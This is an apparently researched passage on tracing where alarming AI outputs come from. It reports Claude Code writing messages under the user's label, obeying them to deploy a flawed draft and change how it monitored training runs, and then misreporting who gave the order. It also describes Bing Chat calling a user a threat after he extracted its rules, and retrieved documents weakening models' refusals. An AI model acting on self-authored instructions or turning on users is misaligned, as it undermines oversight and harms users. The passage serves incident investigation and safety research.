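An investigator who tested Grok with search switched off could easily miss this behaviour, because the model couldn't look up Musk's posts. It would be a mistake to conclude from this test that the posts had caused the earlier searches.

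### The surname "Hitler"

On 13 July, Riley Goodside asked Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version, to return its surname and no other text. It answered "Hitler". He posted a recording of the same answer in five separate chats, and other users soon confirmed it, according to TechIssuesToday (2025). One of them asked for a first name and got "Adolf".

xAI's statement of 15 July, which Willison (2025) reproduces, gives an explanation. Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about the "MechaHitler" posts. By then xAI had removed the instructions that it blamed for those posts and had released a new model. The old posts still affected the answer because people were talking about them.

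Outsiders could check part of xAI's explanation. TechIssuesToday describes a screenshot in which Grok's reasoning refers to recent posts on X about Grok 4 Heavy giving its surname as "Hitler". People who posted the answer to mock it had therefore given the model a source for repeating it. But the screenshot can't show what Grok found the first time, before anyone had written about the surname. Willison (2025) had complained the day before, about a different puzzle, that xAI hides how Grok 4 Heavy produces its answers. The meme is a plausible explanation for the first few answers, but the evidence for it is xAI's own account.

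Goodside's five chats show that Grok and its search tool together produced the answer reliably. A model that gave the answer half the time would do so five times in a row only about 3% of the time. But repeating the question couldn't establish whether the name came from the model or from X, because Grok could have searched the web in each chat and found the same jokes.

Some users got other answers, including "Smith", "4" and "None". This doesn't prove that the answer came from a search, because a model can give different answers to the same question in the same context.

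xAI's repair doesn't settle the question either. The company told Grok to avoid searching when asked about its own identity, and also told it to distrust outside descriptions of itself and rely on the identity it already knew. If the surname disappeared afterwards, either change could have been responsible.

Even if xAI's account is correct, the search doesn't explain the whole answer. Grok could have answered that it had no surname, but it presented a joke about itself as fact, much as Google's overviews did with satire.

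Some press reports conflated these episodes. TweakTown's *Grok is now calling itself 'MechaHitler'* attributed the antisemitic posts to Grok 4, which xAI released the day after they appeared. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* presented the meme explanation as xAI's account of the antisemitic responses in general. Either article could easily lead a reader to think that one model had kept producing Nazi content on its own. According to xAI, an older version of Grok wrote the posts while following bad instructions, and a newer version retrieved jokes about them.

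### Bing Chat in February 2023

Chatbots were retrieving reports about themselves well before Grok. In February 2023, when Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine, Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got it to print its confidential rules and posted them on Twitter. He then told the chatbot his name and asked for its honest opinion of him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him.

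Willison (2023) reproduces the transcript in *Bing*. The chatbot searched for "Marvin von Hagen" and then for "Bing Chat". In its reply, it mentioned his tweet about the rules, called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety" and wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you." Von Hagen (2023) tweeted about the exchange, writing that the chatbot had "found out that I tweeted her rules".

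The chatbot must have got the news of von Hagen's tweet from the search because, according to its rules, its training knowledge ended in 2021. Its offer to "perform a similar but harmless task" closely follows the wording of those rules, and the choice between the rules and his safety came from his question.

The source of the hostility is less clear. In another conversation that Willison quotes, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, argued about it at length and told the user, "You have not been a good user." That argument didn't involve news about Bing, so the chatbot could evidently turn hostile without reading about itself, though the search results may have given it a person to target.

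Other testers saw similar behaviour. In a long conversation with an Associated Press reporter, the chatbot complained about past coverage of its mistakes, denied having made them and compared the reporter to Hitler. When a Tom's Hardware writer asked who had harmed it, the chatbot named von Hagen and Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who had also exposed its weaknesses.

Microsoft responded by limiting the number of consecutive questions on one topic, according to NPR's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). That might help if long conversations were the problem. But von Hagen seems to have received his reply at the start of a conversation, since it begins "Hello, this is Bing", an introduction the rules allowed only there.

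### When another model invented the text

In March 2023, just after Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public, a user asked Bard how long it would be before Google shut it down. Bard answered that Google had already done so on 21 March because too few people were using it. Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* (2023) traced this answer to a comment on the discussion site Hacker News joking that Bard would last a year. By the next morning, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was telling people that Bard had closed, drawing on articles about Bard's error, including Windows Central's own.

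Another model may have contributed. The Verge's *Google and Microsoft’s chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) mentions that somebody had used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the shutdown. Bard could have taken its claim about low usage from such a text or made it up. Bing's chatbot corrected its answer before The Verge's reporter had finished the article, so there was little time to investigate.

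A false story can last much longer if nobody recognises it as a chatbot's mistake. Lily Ray specialises in search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of getting web pages to rank well. In 2025 she asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the latest news in her field. Ray (2026) recalls in *The AI Slop Loop* that its answer described Google's "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update". A core update is a broad change to how Google ranks pages, and this one had never happened. Google hadn't named its core updates in years, and nobody had messaged her about a new one. Perplexity's two citations led to articles on SEO agencies' blogs that she judged to be AI-generated.

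LeadAdvisors' *Google September Core Update* (2025), a guide on a marketing agency's website, shows why such a page can be convincing. It describes the update as "code-named 'Perspective'" and lists the removal of a search setting called "num=100" among its key changes. A September recap by Search Engine Roundtable (2025) confirms that Google had blocked that setting. It also reports a real spam update, which began in August and finished on 22 September. A reader who looked up only the search setting would find the guide correct about it. It isn't clear whether a person or a model wrote the guide.

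Ray's working theory of how the story spread is that a model invents a detail in one article, automated websites copy it, and other systems then find several pages that agree. She doesn't identify the first page, so a person may have invented the update. If she is right, the invention was model-originated behaviour in the system that wrote the first article and relayed content in Perplexity's answer, so it would be a mistake to count it as Perplexity's own invention.

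Her theory also emphasizes repetition, but her later test suggests that one page can be enough. In January 2026 she published an AI-generated article about another fake core update, which said Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". No other site made the claim. Within 24 hours an AI Overview presented the update as real and connected the pizza to Google's trouble with pizza queries in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but noted that it didn't match Google's official announcements.

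Copies matter more when someone tries to check or remove a false claim. Two blogs that copied the same article provide no more evidence than one, although an answer that cites both looks better supported. Ray deleted her article after other sites had begun to pick it up, but she couldn't delete what they had published. She had no control over the pages about the September update, and months later ChatGPT and Google's AI features were still describing it as fact. When she questioned a model further, its answer seemed to acknowledge that the update wasn't real. The model may have had better information all along, or it may just have agreed with her.

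A blog post by Something Inc. gets the story of the loop wrong. It says that Ray invented the September update herself as an experiment, which confuses it with her test in January. A search system that retrieved the post could repeat this error about where the false update came from.

A model can reduce the risk by choosing its sources more carefully. When Ray asked ChatGPT's paid GPT-5.4 model about a real core update in March 2026, it added the names of two recognised specialists to its searches and looked for answers on their pages. The model chose those sources itself, just as Grok chose to search for Musk.

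## Retrieved documents that change how a model behaves

A retrieved document can make a model willing to write something that the document doesn't contain. Someone tracing the source of an alarming answer will probably start by searching the retrieved pages for its wording, but the lack of a match doesn't show that the model misbehaved unaided.

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, for a guide to escaping the police in a car chase, and it refused. When they repeated the request along with five passages from Wikipedia, it wrote the guide. Two passages were about car chases in general. The others covered legal criticism of police pursuits, a wanted bank robber, and the trouble Spitfire pilots had escaping a faster German fighter. None advised drivers on how to get away, and most of the points in the guide don't appear in the passages.

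The model reused one detail from a passage about GPS trackers that let police follow a car without chasing it, and its guide recommended the same trackers to the fleeing driver. Most of the rest came from what the model had learned in training, although it had been told to use only the documents. The guide isn't in any of the five passages, but the model had refused to write it without them, so this looks like context-induced behaviour.

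### Unsafe answers from safe documents

A single pair of answers could differ by chance, but An and colleagues tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, both without documents and with the five Wikipedia passages that best matched each question. (The "RAG" in their title stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from.) Llama Guard 2, Meta's classifier for harmful text, labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

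Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without retrieved documents and 9.2% of the time with them. Some of the increase came from documents that contained a harmful answer, but only 5.3% of the sets of five documents included one. With the remaining sets, which the researchers classed as safe, the model still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. Adding safe documents raised the rate from 3.6% to 11.4% for GPT-4o and from 0.3% to 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All eleven models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

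Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers also covered more subjects, going from 7 of the study's 16 categories of harm without documents to all 16 with them. Other models given the same passages changed in different ways, so the passages alone can't have determined the outcome.

These figures give a minimum for how many of the unsafe answers depended on the documents. Asked 1,000 harmful questions, Llama-3-8B would give 79 unsafe answers with safe documents and about 3 without them, so at least 76 of the 79 (96%) depended on the documents. Mistral-7B v0.3 would give 350 with safe documents and 205 without, so the minimum is only about 40%. Zephyr, a version of Mistral without its safety training, gave slightly fewer unsafe answers with safe documents than with none, so blaming Wikipedia for its answers would wrongly excuse the model.

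How much a retrieved document matters in Bayes' rule depends heavily on the model. Safe documents made an unsafe answer about 26 times as likely from Llama-3-8B and about twice as likely from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the documents from the effect of being asked to use them. Models were told to answer from their own knowledge when they had no documents, and to use only the documents when they had them. A version that allowed both gave nearly the same results, so letting models use their own knowledge seems to matter little, but that version still asked them to work from sources. An and colleagues suspect that this kind of request is unlike what the models saw in safety training, which developers designed mainly for use without retrieval.

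### Doubts about the label "safe"

The 7.9% figure depends on which documents count as safe. An and colleagues doubted their classifier, Llama Guard 2, because it was trained mainly on chatbot answers and often flagged harmless documents. They therefore used Llama-3-70B as a second classifier and counted a document as unsafe only if both models flagged it. They also read the flagged documents and removed the remaining false alarms.

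These precautions deal with harmless documents that the classifier called harmful. The opposite error, calling a harmful document safe, matters more for the 7.9%. A document counted as safe if either model failed to flag it, which makes this error more likely than with one model. An unsafe answer copied from a missed document would look like evidence that safe documents make models unsafe. The researchers checked a sample by hand and judged that the method worked well, but they don't report how often it missed harmful documents.

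Classification errors could explain part of the increase, but probably not most of it. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time when it received a harmful set of documents. Suppose that missed harmful sets had the same effect and that truly safe documents had none, leaving the rate at 0.3%. About 24% of the supposedly safe sets would then have to be harmful to produce an average of 7.9%, and the method would have missed more than four harmful sets for each one it caught. Missed documents would probably be milder than the flagged ones, so the share of harmful sets would have to be even higher.

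The labels on the answers may also be unreliable. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) had five classifiers, including Llama Guard 2, judge each answer twice, once with only the user's question and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages added. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average. The researchers checked a sample of 150 changes by hand and found that 64% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. An and colleagues avoided this problem by showing their classifier only the question and the answer, but the result suggests that such classifiers perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

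### Refusals with Wikipedia and the web

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how often five models refused requests as plain chatbots and as agents, programs in which the model can decide whether to use a tool such as a search engine. One agent searched Wikipedia, and two others searched the web using software called Agno and AutoGen. The table shows refusal rates on XSTest, a set of 200 harmful requests.

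| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web (Agno) | Web (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 95% | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89% | 85% |

Every model refused less often with retrieval, but an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. The researchers also scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. With retrieval from Wikipedia, Llama's average fell only slightly, from 4.96 to 4.81, while Qwen's fell from 4.91 to 4.27.

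Refusals are even harder to interpret on another of their tests, which is about stereotypes. Llama refused 80% of these questions without retrieval and 50% with Wikipedia. Even a copy of the model with its refusal mechanism deliberately disabled refused more, at 74%. But one of the questions is whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries, and a model that has just retrieved the employment statistics can reasonably answer it.

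Yu and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". They base this on a further experiment with Llama that varied how many documents the agent fetched and how well its search worked. Fetching a single document lowered refusals, and fetching ten at a time over four rounds of searching lowered them only slightly more. With an improved search, which found the right articles about three times as often on a separate test, the agent was no less safe and often slightly safer.

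This is good evidence that the number of documents and the accuracy of the search matter little. But the agent always searched in response to the request, so the documents were presumably on roughly the right subject. Because the researchers didn't test unrelated documents, their claim that the retrieved text hardly matters is broader than their evidence.

Unlike the plain chatbots, the agents also had instructions from the agent software to search, fetch and summarise. Yu and colleagues suggest that these may override safety instructions. When they told the agents to consider ethics before searching and to check their answers afterwards, the refusal rate of Llama's AutoGen agent on a second set of harmful requests rose from 61% to 82%, the same as without retrieval. Refusal rates for most of the other agents recovered only partly.

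### Four kinds of context

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, varied the subject of the documents directly. They gave five models the same harmful questions in four conditions:

- no documents;
- a document that contains the answer;
- documents on the same topic that don't contain the answer;
- random documents on harmless subjects, such as birds or botanical gardens.

The researchers supplied the documents themselves, so a poor search engine couldn't make a model look safe by failing to find the answer. Anthropic's Claude wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles that contain the answers. The main test uses 346 questions, with at most 20 from each of 20 categories of harm, and another model checked that the on-topic documents didn't answer them. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, meaning its reply contained the answer from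 the article.

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | On-topic documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Llama's jump from 6.4% to 41.3% presumably came mostly from relaying the document, which contained the answer. On-topic documents didn't help it, and with random ones it gave almost no correct answers.

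A correct answer to a harmful question isn't always harmful. Some correct answers described historical events, for example, and the safety classifiers didn't flag them. The accuracy figures can also miss harmful material that a model adds from memory, because dangerous information counts as incorrect if it neither matches the article's answer nor serves the same purpose. A low score may also mean that the model didn't know the answer. On harmless questions, the same models were right less than 10% of the time without documents and more than 80% of the time with a document that contained the answer.

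Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured harmfulness separately. Three classifiers (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) judged each answer, which counted as unsafe if at least two flagged it. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when a document contained the answer. With on-topic documents, the rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral fell to about the level without documents, or lower. Phi's rate stayed slightly above that level, and Qwen's was clearly higher. Qwen's accuracy had hardly changed, so the accuracy table alone would not have shown the effect.

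In one example, Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, it noted that they didn't contain the information, then described what to do anyway. With random documents, it noted the same thing and stopped.

The classifiers often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard but only 0.47 and 0.48 for the pairs that included ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma, which has no fraud category, flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud, while the other two flagged about 15% and 16%. The differences between conditions looked broadly similar under each classifier, so they are more reliable than any single rate.

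### Subject, length and the presence of documents

All five models were safest with the random documents. This weakens the explanation that long contexts make a model less safe because its safety training mostly used short ones. It also weakens Yu and colleagues' suggestion that the mere presence of retrieved text is enough to make a model less safe. If either were the main cause of the earlier results, articles about birds should have made the models less safe too.

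The test isn't decisive, however. In the researchers' published example, the three random documents total about 8,300 characters and the three on-topic documents about 33,900, so the random condition may be a weak test of the effect of length. The instructions also told the models to answer only from the documents. A model that obeys can't use an article on birds to answer a question about weapons, so it will look safe whether or not it would otherwise have refused. An and colleagues found something similar in Gemma-7B, which seemed unaffected by retrieval partly because it often failed to find information that was in the documents.

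Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, got a similar result with web pages. They gave eight open models harmful requests with and without saved web pages, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 with a page on the subject of the request and 1.72 with a page on something else.

Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised the average to 2.25. One of them covered only how to evacuate a building and report an incident, but a model that had refused to write a threatening message wrote a detailed one when given that page. The harmful details in such answers were often missing from the page, and the models refused again when the researchers masked subject-specific words. Their explanation is that a page on a dangerous subject, even a warning, activates related knowledge the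 model already has.

The effect was small in several commercial models. Pages that argued against the request raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1, but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.61.

A relevant page doesn't affect every model, which may explain the main conflict between the studies. An and colleagues found more unsafe answers with safe documents in most of their models, while *RAG-Safety-Bench* found a clear increase with on-topic documents only in Qwen. The two studies have no model in common. Nawal and colleagues tested three of the models in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, and their results for pages that argued against the request follow the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 1.97 to 2.90, while Gemma-3-12B's barely changed (2.02 to 1.97) and Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 1.76 to 1.93. Llama's score may be too low, because nearly half of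 its replies in this set-up contained only a request to fetch the page. Even so, two teams that used different documents, questions and graders both found Qwen the most vulnerable of the three.

The questions may also have contributed to the conflict. An and colleagues included writing tasks, such as a misleading political speech, which a model can do from general knowledge. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out such tasks and asked for specific information. They also excluded on-topic documents that gave even part of the answer, whereas some of the documents that An and colleagues classed as safe may have contained part of it.

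The order of events matters as well as the text. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, models scored an average of 2.66 when they received the harmful request before fetching the page, and 2.44 when they fetched the same page for an innocent request and received the harmful one afterwards. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to refuse once it has started work on a request. Anyone who re-runs an incident therefore needs to know when the model fetched each page.

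### Examples that a model continues

In all these experiments the user asked for something harmful, but text in the context can also produce bad answers to innocent questions. In emergent misalignment, a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving reckless financial advice, and begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first observed this in models given additional training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that needs only examples in the context.

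In one experiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview received eight pieces of reckless financial advice, either as a series of questions and answers with a space for the model to answer the next question, or as excerpts from documents. On 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime, 28.6% of the model's responses were misaligned when the advice came as questions and answers, compared with 1.1% when it came as excerpts. Reckless advice about extreme sports produced nearly the same gap. Another model graded the responses, and human raters who didn't know which form the advice had taken confirmed the difference.

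One of the unrelated questions was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended that the user cut off their sources of support when it had been given the question-and-answer examples. When it had been given the documents, it recommended learning the language gradually and getting to know people. Searching the context would not turn up the bad advice, because the examples were about something else.

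The effect depended on whether the text looked like behaviour for the model to continue. When Liu and colleagues added an instruction to keep to the style and attitude of the documents, the share of misaligned answers after the financial documents rose from 0% to 54.3%. With harmless documents of the same length, the instruction had no effect. Retrieved text can also contain instructions, which a model may follow as if the user had given them.

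Retrieved pages seem unlikely to cause this broad misbehaviour merely by containing bad advice. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues used a search to retrieve documents from a collection in which half were harmful. Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sport questions, but these figures rose to 18.8% and 54.5% when it was also instructed to continue the text. Even with that instruction, the financial documents produced misaligned answers to the wider set of questions only 4.5% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from zero.

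A model's own earlier answers may be a more likely cause of misaligned behaviour than retrieved documents. xAI's Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when the financial advice appeared as its previous replies and the user asked it to continue in the same way. The rate was below 2% when the same advice appeared as the output of a tool, which is how search results often reach a model. Gemini responded about equally to both. An investigator therefore needs to know both what the text was and how the product presented it to the model. In another of the researchers' tests, a system prompt that described the text as untrusted evidence reduced Gemini's rate of misaligned answers from 40–56% to zero.

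GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between the two forms of the advice. Eight bad examples in the context could therefore plausibly explain a strange answer from Gemini, but would be a poor explanation for the same answer from Claude Opus 4.8.

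## Text supplied by users and by other agents

A user's message is part of the context, so a model can repeat it as easily as a retrieved page. Suppose a playwright asks a chatbot to translate her villain's line from German: "Ich habe sie alle belogen, und ich würde es wieder tun." The chatbot answers, "I lied to all of them, and I would do it again." If someone shares a screenshot of only the answer, the chatbot appears to be admitting that it deceives people and has no regrets.

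The crop removes the context a reader needs to judge how likely a harmless model would be to write that sentence. Almost any competent model, honest or not, would translate the line that way, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the answer is no evidence that the chatbot is dishonest.

If a user asks a chatbot to repeat a sentence, anyone with the prompt can find the same words there. A translation is harder to trace because it may share no words with the prompt. A summary may leave out a phrase such as "the author claims" and so present the contents of the user's document as fact.

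When a user asks a model to continue a story or play a role, the user supplies the character and the model writes new sentences. Those sentences are context-induced behaviour, but the request may explain only part of their content. For example, a request to play a grumpy ship's computer explains why a chatbot complains about the crew, but not why it writes a workable plan to poison them.

Models can also take on a role that nobody assigned. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a training method meant to make models less eager to please. Some of the resulting models answered as a character in the user's story instead of as the assistant. For example, a user who described a quarrel with a landlord might have got a reply written as the landlord. Although the characters came from users' text, the researchers suspect that the training objective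 caused the models to adopt those roles. A further round of training that favoured the assistant's voice greatly reduced the problem.

### Using a statement and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with "Bananas have a peel", which uses the word "bananas", and "'Bananas' has 7 letters", which mentions it. People also mention words when they report what somebody else said. The chatbot that translated the villain's line mentioned it, even though its answer had no quotation marks.

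A model can relay text with or without endorsing it. Google's overview about eating rocks repeated a joke from the Onion and presented it as true health advice. Finding an answer's words in the prompt therefore shows where they came from, but not whether the model endorsed them.

Gligorić and colleagues tested whether automatic systems can distinguish hateful or false statements from replies that rebut them. The replies often repeated part of the original, as in "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". A good classifier should flag the original but not the rebuttal. The table shows how often five systems got this wrong for hate speech.

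| System | Rebuttals flagged as hate speech | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

The hate speech sample was small, so most of these figures could be off by 5 to 10 percentage points. GPT-4 also flagged 10.2% of the rebuttals of misinformation as misinformation. When the researchers asked it whether a rebuttal used or mentioned the offending words, it wrongly chose "used" for 20.0% of the hate speech rebuttals and 23.4% of the misinformation ones. These mistakes seem to make false flags more likely, since GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the rebuttals it had misread in this way, compared with 4.5% of the others. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors.

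Even a grader with a modest error rate can greatly overestimate how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a model rebuts hateful comments in 990 answers and is hateful in 10. A grader with GPT-4's error rates would flag 88 of the rebuttals and 8 of the hateful answers, so about 92% of the flagged answers would be rebuttals.

### Newer graders

GPT-4 is an old model, and there is less evidence about how well newer graders handle quotation. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, on slurs that members of the targeted group had reclaimed. The classifier flagged reclaimed uses of two of the three slurs at high rates and put them in the same hate category as the derogatory uses. The speakers were using the slurs, not quoting them, so the study doesn't measure errors on quotation. But it suggests that the classifier reacts to a word and gives too little weight to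 what the speaker means by it.

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) presents an 18-item test in which a grader must tell real commands from quoted ones and resolve other ambiguities. A language model graded 54 answers to these items and could see the expected behaviour for each. It agreed with Reynolds's labels 66.7% to 98.1% of the time, depending on the kind of label. Most answers deserved the same label, so a grader that always chose the most common label would have done about as well. The model agreed with none of the labels on answers that Reynolds considered a safety risk.

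This pilot has only 18 items and one person's labels, so it can't give an error rate for quotation. Reynolds also cites an experiment by Alloula and colleagues (2026) in which graders received altered definitions of what was unsafe. The graders changed about 5% of their verdicts, but following the altered definitions would have changed more than 15%. Telling a grader that quotations don't count may therefore help less than hoped.

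Some graders don't see the prompt. *ForeSight* (2026), a method for spotting harmful answers early, uses a grader that is told it will receive only the model's output and should judge "that text alone". This can be reasonable for stopping dangerous text from reaching people, since instructions for making malware are dangerous even if the model only translated them. It is a poor way to measure a model's disposition, because the grader sees every answer without the prompt that led to it. Adding more graders won't correct this. The classifiers in *RAG-Safety-Bench* often disagreed with one another, but graders that all lack the prompt could easily make the same mistake, such as agreeing that the playwright's chatbot had confessed.

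*The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the characters that models adopt, gives its grader both the request and the response. The grader decides whether the model is answering as an AI assistant or as the assigned role. An investigator could make the same check before assuming that "I" in an answer refers to the model.

### Confusion over who said what

Chat software wraps each message in markers that show whether the operator, the user or the model wrote it. The model reads the whole conversation as one long text and relies on these markers to tell the speakers apart. If the model misreads the markers, or the software misplaces them, the model can follow its own words as if they were the user's.

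In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Claude, running in Anthropic's programming assistant, to list the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude found them, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft with the errors in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was your message!"

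Dwyer's follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), collects similar reports. In one, Claude wrote an instruction to shut down a rented processor and then attributed it to the user. Dwyer first blamed the software around the model for labelling Claude's reasoning as user messages. Readers then reported the same problem with other products, including ChatGPT, so a fault in one program was less likely to be the whole explanation. The problem also seemed to happen more often when a conversation had nearly filled the context window.

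On the forum LessWrong, Edward James Young reported that Claude Code sometimes wrote itself messages labelled as coming from a human while it was monitoring training runs unattended. Some of the messages told it to change how it monitored the runs, and it obeyed. In a case another user posted, Claude had asked whether to save some changes, and a message appeared telling it to go ahead. The user interrupted to say they hadn't typed it. Claude agreed and ignored the message.

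Commenters on Young's post suggested that the markers had broken or that Anthropic had trained the model to predict users' messages as well as its own. One worried that a model could invent a user's permission for something it was already inclined to do, such as skipping a test. Nobody in the discussion tested these ideas.

To find out what happened, an investigator needs the raw text the model received, including the markers, and a separate record of what the user typed. If the software had put Claude's words under the user's marker, even an obedient model would have followed them. If the marker was correct, the model misread it. In either case, someone who trusted the conversation on the screen might blame the user for an order the model wrote.

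The confusion can also involve retrieved text. *Claude 3.7 again thinking I'm showing it information*, a complaint on the feedback forum of the search company Kagi, describes a model that insisted the user had provided the results of its own search. But if Kagi's software put those results inside the user's message, the model was reading its context correctly.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, measured how well 25 open models keep track of their own messages. They put the same text in a message marked as the model's, the user's or the operator's, and asked the model who had written it. Seven models recognised the messages marked as their own. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for messages marked as its own and at most 0.07 for the others.

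Another six models internally represented their own messages differently but couldn't report whose they were. The remaining twelve showed neither ability. When the researchers edited the internal signal in six of the seven models that could identify their own messages, the models stopped claiming those messages. Adding the signal to a user's message made the models more likely to claim it, though the size of the effect varied widely.

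The test measures whether a model can read the markers, not whether it can recognise its own writing, since the text needn't have come from the model. Claude wasn't among the models tested, so the results can't explain Dwyer's case. But they are a good reason not to rely on a model's answer about who wrote something. Most of the models tested couldn't answer correctly even when given the evidence, and one that could would still be wrong if the software had misplaced a marker.

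Models that share their internal memory do even worse. *Mine or Yours?* (2026) found that a model that received another's memory directly claimed the other's assignment as its own in about 49% of answers, and never did so without the memory link. This rate probably doesn't apply to most agents, because they communicate in text, which keeps the two sources more separate.

### Collections of posted incidents

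A posted screenshot is often the first evidence of an AI incident, and sometimes the only evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants investigations to establish which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also wants them to look for the training that might have caused the behaviour. A screenshot without the full prompt can't establish the conditions, and neither can a thousand such screenshots.

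Moltbook shows the effect this gap can have. It is a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only, which opened on 28 January 2026. Screenshots soon spread worldwide that seemed to show agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reviews the evidence that people were behind much of the activity on Moltbook. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news outlet 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots showed posts linked to people's marketing accounts or, as with the faked Google overviews, posts that didn't exist.

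The posts don't include the prompts behind them, so Li used their timing to infer human influence. Moltbook agents typically wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, but an owner can prompt one at any moment. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Li counted accounts with a result below 0.5 (regular posting) as autonomous and those above 1 (irregular posting) as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral themes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

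Timing is indirect evidence of authorship. An owner could dictate every word of a post that goes out on schedule, and a technical fault could make an independent agent look irregular. For example, an agent that posted every four hours 20 times in a row and then missed two days would score about 1.5, unless the calculation left out the gap. Li also checked the posts for signs of human involvement, such as advertising, and found no association with timing. Li concludes that the two measures capture different kinds of influence, but there would also be no association if timing were a poor guide to who wrote the posts.

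A 44-hour shutdown offers some support for the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents after it ended, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Irregular accounts therefore seem to have had attentive owners, though those owners didn't necessarily write the posts.

An agent that posts without human help still works from text its owner supplied. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If an owner uses such a file to tell an agent to despise humans, and the agent then posts a manifesto against them, the manifesto is context-induced behaviour and weak evidence about the underlying model. A manifesto typed by a person is no evidence about any model. A collection that labels both as "AI output" will overstate how often models turn against people.

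Researchers have required different levels of proof that such text comes from AI agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), another study of Moltbook, relied on the site's description of itself and on posting volumes that suggest automation, such as one account's 6,384 posts in 15 days. It did not verify that the accounts were non-human, and it limits its conclusions to text that looks as if an agent wrote it. This approach is reasonable for studying the posts as writing, but it does not provide enough evidence to show how models tend to behave.

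About 1,500 Moltbook accounts passed Li's test for regular posting, and some of their posts may well show how agents behave when nobody is prompting them, so it would be a mistake to dismiss everything on the site as staged by humans. The famous screenshots are poor evidence of such behaviour because people chose which ones to share.

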